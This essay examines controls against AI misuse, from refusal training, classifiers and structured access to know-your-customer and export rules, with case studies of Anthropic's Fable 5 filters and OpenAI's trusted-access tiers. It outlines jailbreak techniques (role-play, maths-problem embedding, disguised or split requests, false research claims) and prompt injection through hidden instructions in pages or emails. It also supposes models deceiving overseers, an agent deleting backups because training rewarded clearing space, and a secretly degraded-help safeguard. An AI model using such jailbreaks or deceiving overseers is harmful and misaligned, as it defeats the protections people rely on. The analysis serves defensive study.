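# Combining technical safeguards with export controls and know-your-customer rules against AI misuse

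## Misuse, and the controls used against it

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the company that developed it. Examples include cloning the voice of a victim's relative to ask for money and having a model write code to break into a hospital's network. Developers and governments try to prevent misuse by judging both the request and the person making it. They can train the model to decline harmful requests or run a filter over requests and answers. They can also check customers' identities and apply export controls, which are laws that require a government licence to supply certain goods and technology to foreigners.

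The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides the harm from misuse into criminal uses of AI-generated content, manipulation of people's beliefs, cyberattacks, and help with biological and chemical weapons. Fraud and hacking incidents are well documented. In one study listeners mistook AI voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time, and in November 2025 an AI developer reported an intrusion in which the attacker had automated 80 to 90% of the effort. The evidence on weapons is thinner because it comes from tests rather than observed incidents. Several developers put extra safeguards on models they released in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice build a biological weapon.

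### Why the remedy looks at the user

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts AI risks by which party, if any, means harm. The scheme was developed for very capable future systems, but the paper applies it to AI in general. In misuse, the user is the adversary and intentionally has the system cause harm that the developer did not want, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power company. In misalignment, the system is the adversary and knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's example is a model that gives its overseers confident answers that stand up to checking, even though it has information showing that the answers are wrong. The other two categories have no adversary. A mistake is harm the system causes without knowing it. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people,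 organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault.

Shah and colleagues define what a model knows broadly. They count a harmful output as misaligned if it has an intrinsic reason, meaning a factor already present in the model or its training from which someone could in principle predict the output, even if the model could not put that factor into words. If a model jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral, and nobody told the model about the funeral, the reason is extrinsic and the output is a mistake. An examiner can therefore assess misalignment, for given inputs, from the model alone, but has to look at how people use the model to assess misuse, because the same output may be harmless in one place and part of a crime in another.

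Making a model more obedient does not prevent misuse. A model that followed instructions perfectly would help a poisoner as carefully as it helped a pharmacist check drug interactions. Shah and colleagues illustrate the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness with a user who asks how to make a bomb. The helpful reply is a set of instructions, and the harmless reply is a refusal. A model that refused every request would be perfectly harmless but useless.

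Models also take instructions from developers, who may tell them to refuse questions about bombs. A model that puts its developer's instructions above its user's provides some protection against misuse, and training a model to refuse is an attempt to make it do this. In a successful jailbreak, a user with harmful intent prompts the model in a way that gets it to do something its developer trained it not to do. Obedience to the developer helps prevent misuse unless the developer's rule depends on a fact the model does not have. For example, a model cannot follow the rule "help locksmiths but not burglars" until somebody finds out which users are locksmiths.

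Police can stop attacks, and the prospect of prison deters most people from attempting them. Shah and colleagues list several ways in which AI could weaken these protections. It could give weapons expertise and something like a large workforce to people who had neither, help them avoid detection, and arrive faster than laws and defences adapt. It also removes the need for accomplices. With enough automation, a person who today could use one car as a weapon might use a fleet. Police and network defenders get AI too, and Shah and colleagues leave open whether it will do more to help attackers avoid detection or to help defenders detect them.

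### Cases that strain the distinction

Some harms are harder to classify than a hacker's attack. For example, a user might tell an agent, an AI system that acts on a computer with little supervision, to free up space on the company's server, and the agent might delete the only backups. The user meant no harm, so this is not misuse, and an identity check would have found an honest employee. It is misalignment if the files were clearly labeled as backups and the agent deleted them because training had rewarded it for clearing space regardless of the consequences. It is a mistake if nothing the agent could access identified the files as backups. Deliberately vague instructions are harder still to classify. A manager who tells an agent to make a critic stop posting, and does not ask how, may want harassment without having ordered it. The conversation log would look much the same whether or not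 the manager wanted harassment.

The user may also be the victim. In prompt injection, one of the attacks on AI systems that Bengio and colleagues describe, an attacker manipulates the system through malicious input. The attacker might hide instructions in a web page or an email that somebody else's agent will read. The attacker deliberately directs the system to do harm, but is not the customer, has no account and has never gone through a check. Shah and colleagues define misuse by what the user intends, which excludes this case. A definition based on whoever directs the system would include it, but even perfect knowledge of the customer would not help prevent the attack. The defence has to depend on the model's ability to tell its user's instructions from other text it reads.

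Negligence falls between malice and accident. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, started an argument over whether existential risks divide neatly into accidents and misuse. One commenter read the post as saying that much of the danger, perhaps most of it, lies in events that nobody intended but that somebody was negligent about. Rohin Shah, the first author of the DeepMind paper, replied that the word "accident" need not excuse anyone, since the Boeing 737 MAX crashes were accidents and people blame Boeing for them. The dispute is mostly about words, but it matters for the choice of controls. Liability law might reach a developer that releases a model without testing its safeguards, but an identity check cannot, because it screens customers.

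Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argue more broadly, in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, that talk of misuse and accidents focuses attention on the last step in a chain of causes, the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved, and so on remedies that act at that step. One of their examples is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in 2018. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make their car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. The paper's other example is the European railways of 1914, which worked as intended and were not misused, but whose interlocking timetables,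 on one contested reading, pushed governments into rapid, all-or-nothing mobilisation.

The structural view bears directly on identity checks and licences, which try to change only a malicious person's access. If AI makes attacks generally cheaper to carry out than to defend against, screening individual customers can leave the underlying problem in place. However, Zwetsloot and Dafoe offer the structural view to complement the study of misuse, not replace it. That seems right, because a structural account of why software is so insecure would not help a company decide whether to sell a hacking tool to a particular customer.

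If misuse means harm against the developer's intent, a company that builds a system to manipulate voters does not misuse it, because the company intends the manipulation. Bengio and colleagues use a wider definition, which covers any actor's deliberate use of AI to cause harm, including a company's or a government's. They also discuss tampering, in which someone interferes with a model's development to plant a hidden objective. Some researchers worry that a small group could gain covert influence over very capable models this way, while others expect security measures to prevent it, and nobody has established that it is feasible in practice. The controls against misuse all need a trustworthy party to run them. Identity checks don't protect against the company that runs them, and a government that issues licences is unlikely to refuse itself one, so protection from these parties has to come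 from courts, auditors and voters.

The DeepMind scheme is meant to group harms that call for similar remedies, and it does this reasonably well despite these cases. Shah and colleagues state that their areas overlap and leave gaps, and Bengio and colleagues say the same of their own three: misuse, malfunctions (which include both unreliable systems and loss of control) and systemic risks from wide deployment. Checking the customer is the obvious remedy where a customer means harm and the company could have found out. It is mostly irrelevant to the deleted backups, the injected instruction and the ambitious developer, so those harms should not be treated as failures of identity checks or as harms that identity checks will prevent.

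### Refusals, classifiers and structured access

A refusal is a model's own trained tendency to decline a request, such as one for instructions to make a nerve agent. Developers instil it late in training by fine-tuning the model on examples of harmless replies to harmful questions, or on pairs of replies with the harmless one labelled as better. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that the effect is shallow and comes mostly from changes to the first few tokens (word fragments) of a reply. Attackers have bypassed refusals by having the model play a role, or by embedding the question in a maths problem whose solution requires the answer.

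A classifier, or filter, is a smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it scores as dangerous. If a jailbreak gets the model to start giving instructions for a nerve agent, a classifier can still cut the answer off before the user sees it. Some classifiers are themselves language models. Those that need the least computation are probes, small networks that read the main model's internal activity as it works. A developer can run a classifier that needs little computation on all traffic and pass the doubtful cases to a larger model or a person. The developer can also respond to a flagged request without ending the conversation, by inserting an instruction that nudges the model towards refusing or by passing the question to a weaker model. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks.

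Shah and colleagues also list the information a classifier might use: the user's prompt, the model's draft reply, the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier conversations, other users' conversations, and background information about the user. Using the later items shifts the filter from assessing the message to assessing the user, which raises privacy concerns and can involve inconvenient identity checks. In practice, a technical safeguard and a customer check can therefore be parts of the same system.

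Structured access means letting people use a model through a service the developer controls, with different permissions for different users, instead of giving them the model itself. Google DeepMind does this with AlphaProteo, a protein-design system open only to selected researchers. For a general model with one dangerous capability, Shah and colleagues describe two arrangements. The developer can keep two versions, offering the complete one through a separate, secured connection to people who have passed a review, and a version without the capability to everyone else. Or it can let everyone use the complete version and check permission only when a request involves the dangerous capability. The second arrangement gives more people access to the full model, but it also adds a layer that simple jailbreaking cannot bypass, because permission depends on the user's account, which the wording of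 a request cannot change.

Structured access depends on the developer keeping control of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own machines and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer cannot recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download. Stolen weights can't be recalled either, so guarding them is part of structured access, even though customers don't see it.

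### Know-your-customer rules

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules come from banking. They require a firm to identify its customers, assess the risk each one poses, monitor their activity and act on suspicion.

Suppose a trading company wants to open an account at an American bank. The bank takes the names of the company and the people behind it, and checks them against proof such as government-issued identity documents, because the law requires it to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. It then assesses the risk, starting by checking the company against lists of known or suspected terrorists. If the company has ties to a high-risk country, the bank investigates further, and may ask for the names of everyone who ultimately owns a share and search the press for signs of crime. Once the account is open, the bank monitors it for connections from sanctioned countries,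 more business than the customer led it to expect, or a change of owner. When something looks wrong, the bank reports it to the authorities.

Shah and colleagues suggested in 2025 that AI developers could do much the same for anyone who wants a dual-use capability, one that is useful for both legitimate work and causing harm. A record of past queries would take the place of past transactions. Users would also submit a written statement of intended use, like the protocols that researchers in sensitive fields submit to a review board, and the developer would keep comparing it with their actual queries. Shah and colleagues described access control in AI as an emerging area with many unexplored options.

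Users can evade AI safeguards by splitting a dangerous task into requests that each look harmless, much as some bank customers have evaded reporting rules. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across several days or several banks, and lawmakers then made the splitting itself a crime. An AI company that sees only one account may miss the pattern, especially if the user sent the other requests to a competitor. Reporting could help, since an authority that hears from many firms can put the pieces together, but it is also the step that intrudes most on customers' privacy.

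### Licences and export controls

Export controls are laws that determine when an exporter needs a licence, which is a government's permission for a particular transaction or activity. For example, a manufacturer that wants to ship a precision machine tool abroad may have to apply for a licence, describe the tool, the buyer and the purpose, and wait for a decision. In the United States, the main export controls on dual-use goods are the Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and applies.

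The Bureau of Industry and Security asks exporters to start by establishing what an item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. The item, the end user or the end use can each trigger a licence requirement. For the item, an exporter reads its entry on the Bureau's Commerce Control List of sensitive goods, software and technology together with a chart of countries, so a chip may go freely to one country but need a licence for another. For the end user, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Control Policy* (2024) contains the rules for the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations and people, and sales to a listed buyer can require a licence even for ordinary goods. For the end use, the same part of the regulations restricts microprocessors and their software and technology when the purpose is military, and other provisions impose similar restrictions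 for nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons. Because two of the three triggers concern the customer, an exporter can hardly comply without some form of KYC.

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats any shipment or transmission out of the United States, by whatever means, as an export. It also counts the "deemed export", the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the country, which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, a guidance page from the particle physics laboratory at Stanford, gives examples such as reading specifications or plans, a conversation, and hands-on training with controlled equipment. The rule covers source code, the version of a program that people can read, but not object code, the compiled version that a machine runs. An American firm therefore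 makes an export when it shows a foreign engineer in California the source code of a controlled program, but not when it gives her the compiled program to use.

The rules also apply after an item has left the United States. Shipping it from one foreign country to another is a re-export, and changing its user or use within one foreign country is a transfer. Either may need a licence. The rules also cover some goods that have never been in the United States. For example, a company that makes advanced chips abroad with certain American technology or equipment may need American permission to sell them.

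These definitions suit items that are sent from one place to another. A customer in Jakarta who uses a program running on a computer in Virginia receives no copy of the program and never sees its source code. In advisory opinions going back to 2009, the Bureau has generally treated remote use of software or computing power as a service, not as an export of the software or the computer. Sending the same customer a copy to install is an export. Controls can still apply to remote use if the screen displays controlled technology, such as the design of a listed part, because someone has then transmitted that technology abroad. Separate rules also restrict the support that Americans may give to foreign weapons programmes by any means. But export controls have generally covered a capability only when the software itself was sent abroad, not when foreign customers just received its output. The Commerce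 Department's June 2026 order against two Claude models, which customers use over the internet, was therefore an odd fit with past practice.

Exporters usually work out for themselves whether they need a licence, but the government can also tell them that they do. A passage in a 2001 copy of the rules allows the Bureau, then called BXA, to inform an exporter "individually by specific notice" that it needs a licence to send specified items to specified end users, because the Bureau sees an unacceptable risk that the items will be used in or diverted to forbidden nuclear activities. Lawyers call the notice an "is informed" letter. GlobalSpec's *Control Policy* (2023), a commercial copy of a later text, requires an exporter whose goods are already in transit when the notice arrives to stop the shipment and not continue without a licence. In August 2022, the chip maker Nvidia disclosed that the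 government had told it that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China.

A letter lets a government act quickly, because it takes effect at once and needs no new public rule. But it binds only the exporter that receives it, so a competitor with a similar product can keep selling until it gets its own letter. Because there is no public rule, outsiders may not learn the reasons for the letter, or even that it exists, unless the company discloses it.

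### One request, two senders

Identical requests to a model can be routine or malicious, depending on who sends them. For example, someone might ask a model to write and run a test that shows whether the web server at a certain address still has a published flaw for which a fix exists. A hospital security engineer who maintains the server might send this request as a routine check that last week's repair worked, while an extortionist might send it as the first step of a break-in.

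The dual-use problem is especially sharp in computer security because attackers and defenders need the same skills. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws the organisers had planted in real software. Whoever runs such a system first has the advantage, whether to fix the flaws or exploit them. Bengio and colleagues warn that overly aggressive safeguards, such as stopping AI systems from answering any security questions, can hamper defenders. Attackers can meanwhile turn to open-weight models, which they can run without a developer monitoring their use.

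A check on the sender can help because a filter that reads only the text has to give identical messages the same answer. Let *p* be the share of senders who mean harm, *B* the benefit of helping one honest sender and *H* the damage from helping one attacker. Answering everyone is worthwhile as long as (1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a thousand people send the request, five of them are attackers, and helping one attacker does 100 times as much damage as helping one honest sender does good. Refusing everyone brings no benefit and no damage. Answering everyone brings 995 units of benefit and 500 of damage, a net gain of 495, but all five attacks go ahead.

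Suppose an identity check passes 900 of the senders, including one attacker, and fails the other 100, including four attackers. Helping only those who pass brings 899 units of benefit and 100 of damage from the one attacker who got through, for a net gain of 799. The check also turns away 96 honest people, who may be students, hobbyists or foreigners without the right papers. It could do worse than answering everyone if, for instance, most honest people failed it and most attackers had good forgeries.

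A sender's explanation is weak evidence, because an attacker can write one too. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers got past filters on weapons questions by claiming to need the information for legitimate research. A developer can still learn a good deal about a sender from a request that goes on to ask how to hide the test from the hospital's antivirus software, and perhaps from the twenty requests before it. The developer could also look beyond the wording and ask for evidence that is harder to fake, for example by having the sender prove control of the server by placing a file of the developer's choosing on it.

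An identity check establishes who holds the account, but the test is legitimate only if the server's owner has permitted it. Someone else may be using the engineer's password. Or the engineer may be who she says she is, with a clean record and a respectable employer, and still have entered the address of a server whose owner never agreed to the test.

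## The refusals and filters on Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies, and Claude Fable 5 went on general sale. According to the launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two differ in their safeguards. Fable 5 is therefore a good example of what a developer can do about misuse without checking its customers' jobs or motives.

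### The layers

Anthropic trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. This kind of training stops many people who simply ask, but it does much less against people who persist. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), an Anthropic paper, reports that 86% of several thousand machine-generated jailbreaks about chemical weapons worked on an earlier model protected only by its training. Newer models don't always refuse more reliably. In Anthropic's tests, the successor to Mythos 5 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

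The next layer is a set of classifiers. Sharma and colleagues describe how Anthropic builds them. Staff first write a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifier should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and what it should block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes many requests and answers of both kinds. Software translates and rewords them and recasts some in the style of known jailbreaks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the result. To cover a new threat, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples without waiting for real attacks.

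In the 2025 design, one classifier read the user's request and another read the model's answer as the model wrote it. After every token, the second classifier estimated how likely the complete answer was to be harmful and cut it off if the estimate passed a threshold. Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of this work. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's outputs.

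When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, the request goes instead to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user sees a notice. A programmer whose innocent question trips the filter still gets a decent answer, so a false positive does less harm than it would with a flat refusal. This is only safe if the weaker model lacks the dangerous skill or has adequate safeguards of its own. In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any rerouting.

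*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a blogger's review of the launch, argues that critics of the filters should have compared being sent to Opus 5% of the time with using Opus all of the time, because customers were never going to get the unfiltered model. That seems right for most customers, but the 5% is an average, and security specialists and biologists are sent to Opus much more often. *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic's September 2026 announcement of the next version, shows some of the performance lost to the safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% with its safeguards on, while Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, scored 60.9%.

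The remaining layers work after the conversation. Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from businesses and from customers who use the models through another company's cloud service. It promised not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. Stored traffic lets Anthropic look for dangerous tasks split across many requests. It also helps staff find harmless requests that the filters blocked. When staff discover a new jailbreak, they can generate many imitations of it and train a new classifier on them, a method Anthropic described in 2025.

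Some business customers disliked data retention. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a system in which the customer stores the data on its own cloud infrastructure and, by default, carries out any human review. Until that system is ready, eligible customers can use the models with no retention, so Anthropic cannot search their past requests.

### The safety margin

Anthropic deliberately has the classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, a practice its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls the safety margin. A classifier gives each request something like a score for danger, and scores near the boundary are unreliable. If the threshold sits exactly where harm begins, many harmful requests will score just below it and get through. Setting the threshold well below that point catches most of them but also blocks many harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much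 larger than for any earlier model.

In a later post, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water system, are far more useful to attackers than to defenders. High-risk dual use includes penetration testing, in which a specialist, with the owner's permission, breaks into a system to find its weak points, and writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools could already find. Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and reading logs. Anthropic meant Fable 5's classifiers to block everything in the first two categories and, as a safety margin, a large fraction of the third. They also blocked some benign requests by mistake.

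Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals do high-risk dual-use work every day. It writes that legitimate cases are distinguished by "who is doing the work, and under what authorization". The classifiers had no good evidence of either, so they treated the hospital engineer and the extortionist the same way. Anthropic planned to keep blocking such requests until it had better ways to limit them to people it knew to be legitimate, and it has since begun to exempt some verified users.

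The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. Many jailbreaks are narrow and get a request only slightly past the filter, so the attacker may get material from inside the margin, which was never very dangerous. Anthropic classed the jailbreaks reported by the end of June as this kind, including the one from Amazon researchers that led to that month's export order.

### What a 99% filter blocks

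Attackers are rare, so a filter with this margin can block far more harmless requests than malicious ones. Suppose that users send 1,000,000 security requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and that a filter catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest. These numbers are invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any filter. The filter blocks 990 malicious requests and lets 10 through. It also blocks 49,950 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Only about 2% of the 50,940 requests it blocks are malicious.

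Blocking 50 harmless requests to stop one attack may still be worthwhile, especially if the 50 people get an answer from a slightly weaker model. But a block is weak evidence that the person who triggered it is an attacker. A company that banned everyone its filter flagged would ban about 50 honest customers for each attacker. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly block no more than about 0.1% of harmless requests while still catching 99% of the malicious ones.

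If the developer widens the margin so that the filter catches 99.9% of malicious requests but wrongly blocks 20% of harmless ones, it stops nine more attacks and blocks another 149,850 harmless requests, or 16,650 for each extra attack. Stopping each of the last few attacks means blocking far more harmless requests than stopping each of the earlier ones. Evidence about the sender could then help more than further tuning.

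Attackers can also try again. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, since a filter that blocks one wording will usually block similar ones, but attackers also learn from their failures. Later analysis of an account's traffic can catch repeated attempts, but this is hard to do fairly because a penetration tester doing legitimate work may set off the filter as often as a criminal does.

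### The tests before launch

Anthropic tested the security filters with its own staff, outside organisations and a bug bounty, which pays people who find flaws. Bounty participants spent more than 1,000 hours and found no universal jailbreak. The outside organisations also found none on long agentic tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief testing period. Another outside partner sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about planning attacks, writing exploits and evading defences, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none.

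Anthropic also ran an automated attacker, which had 400 turns to get the model to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever the filters blocked it. Fable 5 resisted this attacker better than earlier public Claude models did. Anthropic noted that most of these tasks were simple and unlike real attacks, and that it had seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic ones.

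Anthropic defines a universal jailbreak as a prompt, script or other tool that lets a user work with the model as if it had no safeguards. Even if testers find none, jailbreaks that unlock only one skill or work in only one setting may still exist. CyberScoop, a security news site, pointed out on launch day that Anthropic had not said whether testers found any partial jailbreaks.

Sharma and colleagues concentrate on universal jailbreaks because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs reliable help with nearly all of them. If an attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten would be about 0.6%. The argument is weaker for hacking, where a single working exploit can be enough for a break-in and the attacker can test it by running it. A narrow jailbreak may therefore be all that a competent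 criminal needs.

The result is also limited by the amount of testing. If universal jailbreaks turned up randomly at a steady rate, finding none in 1,000 hours would still be consistent, at the usual 95% confidence level, with as many as one every 330 hours or so. A popular model's users could put in that many hours of attacks in a day. Anthropic wrote that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible. It aims to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

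### The Constitutional Classifiers experiments

Anthropic had already seen a filter pass one long test and fail another. For the first, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 took an active part over two months. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody succeeded in an estimated 3,000 hours or more, even though an answer counted if it had half the detail an unguarded model would give. Anthropic traced one apparent success to a bug that let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. However, the prototype was far too strict to sell, because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website.

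Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version and ran automated tests on it. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary of the work, reports that the share of jailbreaks that succeeded fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them. Running the model took 23.7% more computing power, and refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is uncertain because it amounts to only 19 of the 5,000 conversations sampled, too few to be statistically significant. It was more noticeable for questions about chemistry.

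In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it. The filters held for five days, but on the sixth and seventh days four people got through all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration was easier to beat than a real service, partly because participants learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a real weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, when it could normally have investigated the accounts that repeatedly triggered them and patched the weakness.

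*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026), which has the newest published results, found that attackers could beat the older filters by disguising a request or an answer so that neither looked harmful on its own. The paper's new classifier checks the answer together with the request that produced it. Two of these disguises also cut Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74% to 32% and 49%, so an attacker who gets past a filter may get poor advice.

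To save computing power, Cunningham and colleagues screened every exchange with a probe, the kind of classifier that needs the least computation. The probe passed suspicious exchanges, about 5.5% of traffic, to a larger classifier, and the final decision combined both scores. The probe can be oversensitive because its flags only lead to a second check. The complete system added about 3.5% as much computation as the older filters did. In a month-long trial on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

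Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one serious weakness, which got answers to more than five of the eight target questions, but no jailbreak that worked on all eight. The older filters had shown 13 weaknesses in 695,000 attempts. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence is weak because the counts are so small. At the older rate, 198,000 attempts would reveal 3.7 weaknesses on average, and would reveal one or none by chance about one time in nine. Expert attackers working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for an intermediate version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

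These experiments covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and their low rate of false alarms does not apply to Fable 5. Very few people ask how to purify a nerve agent, so a filter on that subject can be strict without bothering many customers. Fable 5's filters covered much of computer security and, at launch, nearly all of biology. Rerouting in up to 5% of sessions reflects how much Anthropic had decided to block, and is weak evidence of whether its classifiers had become less accurate.

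### The hidden safeguards

One of Fable 5's safeguards gave the user no notice. The system card, the safety document that Anthropic publishes with a model, disclosed that Fable 5 would give weaker help to people developing their own advanced AI models (quoted in Willison, 2026, a programmer's blog). Anthropic would do this by changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or using a lightly retrained version, rather than by switching to another model. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

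*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some AI researchers, including Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast.ai, complained that the restriction would slow down AI development. Researchers also objected to its secrecy, which Anthropic agreed to end on 10 June, the day after launch. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, and software developers using the model's programming interface would receive a reason for each refusal. Anthropic kept the restriction itself, defending it partly on national security grounds and partly because its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing models.

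Hiding a safeguard can make it harder to evade, but it harms the honest users caught by mistake much more than a visible safeguard would. An attacker learns from every visible block that the last wording failed, and the 2025 demonstration showed how useful such feedback can be. When the safeguard is hidden, a researcher whose code comes back subtly worse may spend days looking for a fault in her own work, and she can't complain about a block she doesn't know about. Anthropic would also hear of fewer false positives, which makes the filter harder to correct. If only about 2% of blocks are correct, as in the invented example, nearly all the people a hidden safeguard misleads are innocent.

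### Narrower filters, then a pause

Fable 5's filters were broadest in biology. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked, because its tests suggested that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon and because harmful work in this field can closely resemble medicine. For example, making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom.

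On 7 August the company loosened these filters. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier rerouted biology questions about 85% less often. Fable 5 could now help people interpret lab results or understand their symptoms, and help clinicians with more of their work. Questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained little. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research, but the announcement gives no figure for how much it missed.

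Anthropic changed the security filters in September with Fable 5.1. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, could expect about 60% fewer interventions per session, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software flaws, though not to write exploits for them. Outside testers found no jailbreak of the highest severity on the scale Anthropic had proposed over the summer.

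In an essay published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, and had pushed back some launches. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes him as saying that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". In the same essay, Amodei also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that no specific incident prompted the training delay.

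A filter that was good enough for one model can be inadequate for its successor, even if it works just as well. In the invented example, ten malicious requests get through. If the next model made each of them three times as damaging, the filter would have to catch about 99.7% of malicious requests, up from 99%, to keep the total damage the same. Anthropic could try to reach that figure by widening the safety margin again, which would block more honest users' requests, or by waiting for a better classifier. In November it chose to wait, whereas in June it had chosen the wide margin because waiting for better filters would have delayed Fable 5's release by weeks or months.

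## Identity checks that unlock stronger models at OpenAI and Anthropic

A developer whose filter blocks too many honest people can loosen it for users who prove who they are and keep it strict for everyone else. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for computer security work. An applicant submits identity documents and evidence of her work, and the company changes what its safeguards block on her account. The hospital engineer whose request Fable 5 blocked as it would an extortionist's can get help with her test if she applied beforehand.

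### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot called Trusted Access for Cyber alongside its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), the pilot aimed to make restrictions on dual-use requests hinder defenders less. OpenAI also expected many other models with similar skills, including open-weight ones, to appear soon, and wanted defenders to have the tools first.

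In April OpenAI added higher levels of verification and a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* describes this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. "No one should be in the business of picking winners and losers," said Fouad Matin, an OpenAI researcher. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, while Anthropic was offering its strongest model to only about 40 organisations.

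GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on 7 May, so OpenAI's newest generation of models now had three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with two requests. The first is for a program that demonstrates a published flaw in widely used web software. With an ordinary account, GPT-5.5 refuses, perhaps offering to write a scanner that looks for vulnerable versions instead. With trusted access, it provides a working demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on. The second request is to run the demonstration against a live web address. GPT-5.5 refuses this even with trusted access, and offers to plan a safer check of systems the user owns. GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the demonstration and, in the example, breaks into a test machine.

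That request contains no proof that the user has permission to attack the address, so OpenAI relies on what it learned about the customer beforehand, the customer's promise to test only authorised systems, and its own monitoring. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not intend it to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5.

Defenders still complained of refusals, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). On 10 August OpenAI reorganised the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. Daybreak Blue gave approved users the general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol without the filters that normally screen security requests. Daybreak Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less and do better at some specialised tasks, such as combining several flaws into one attack.

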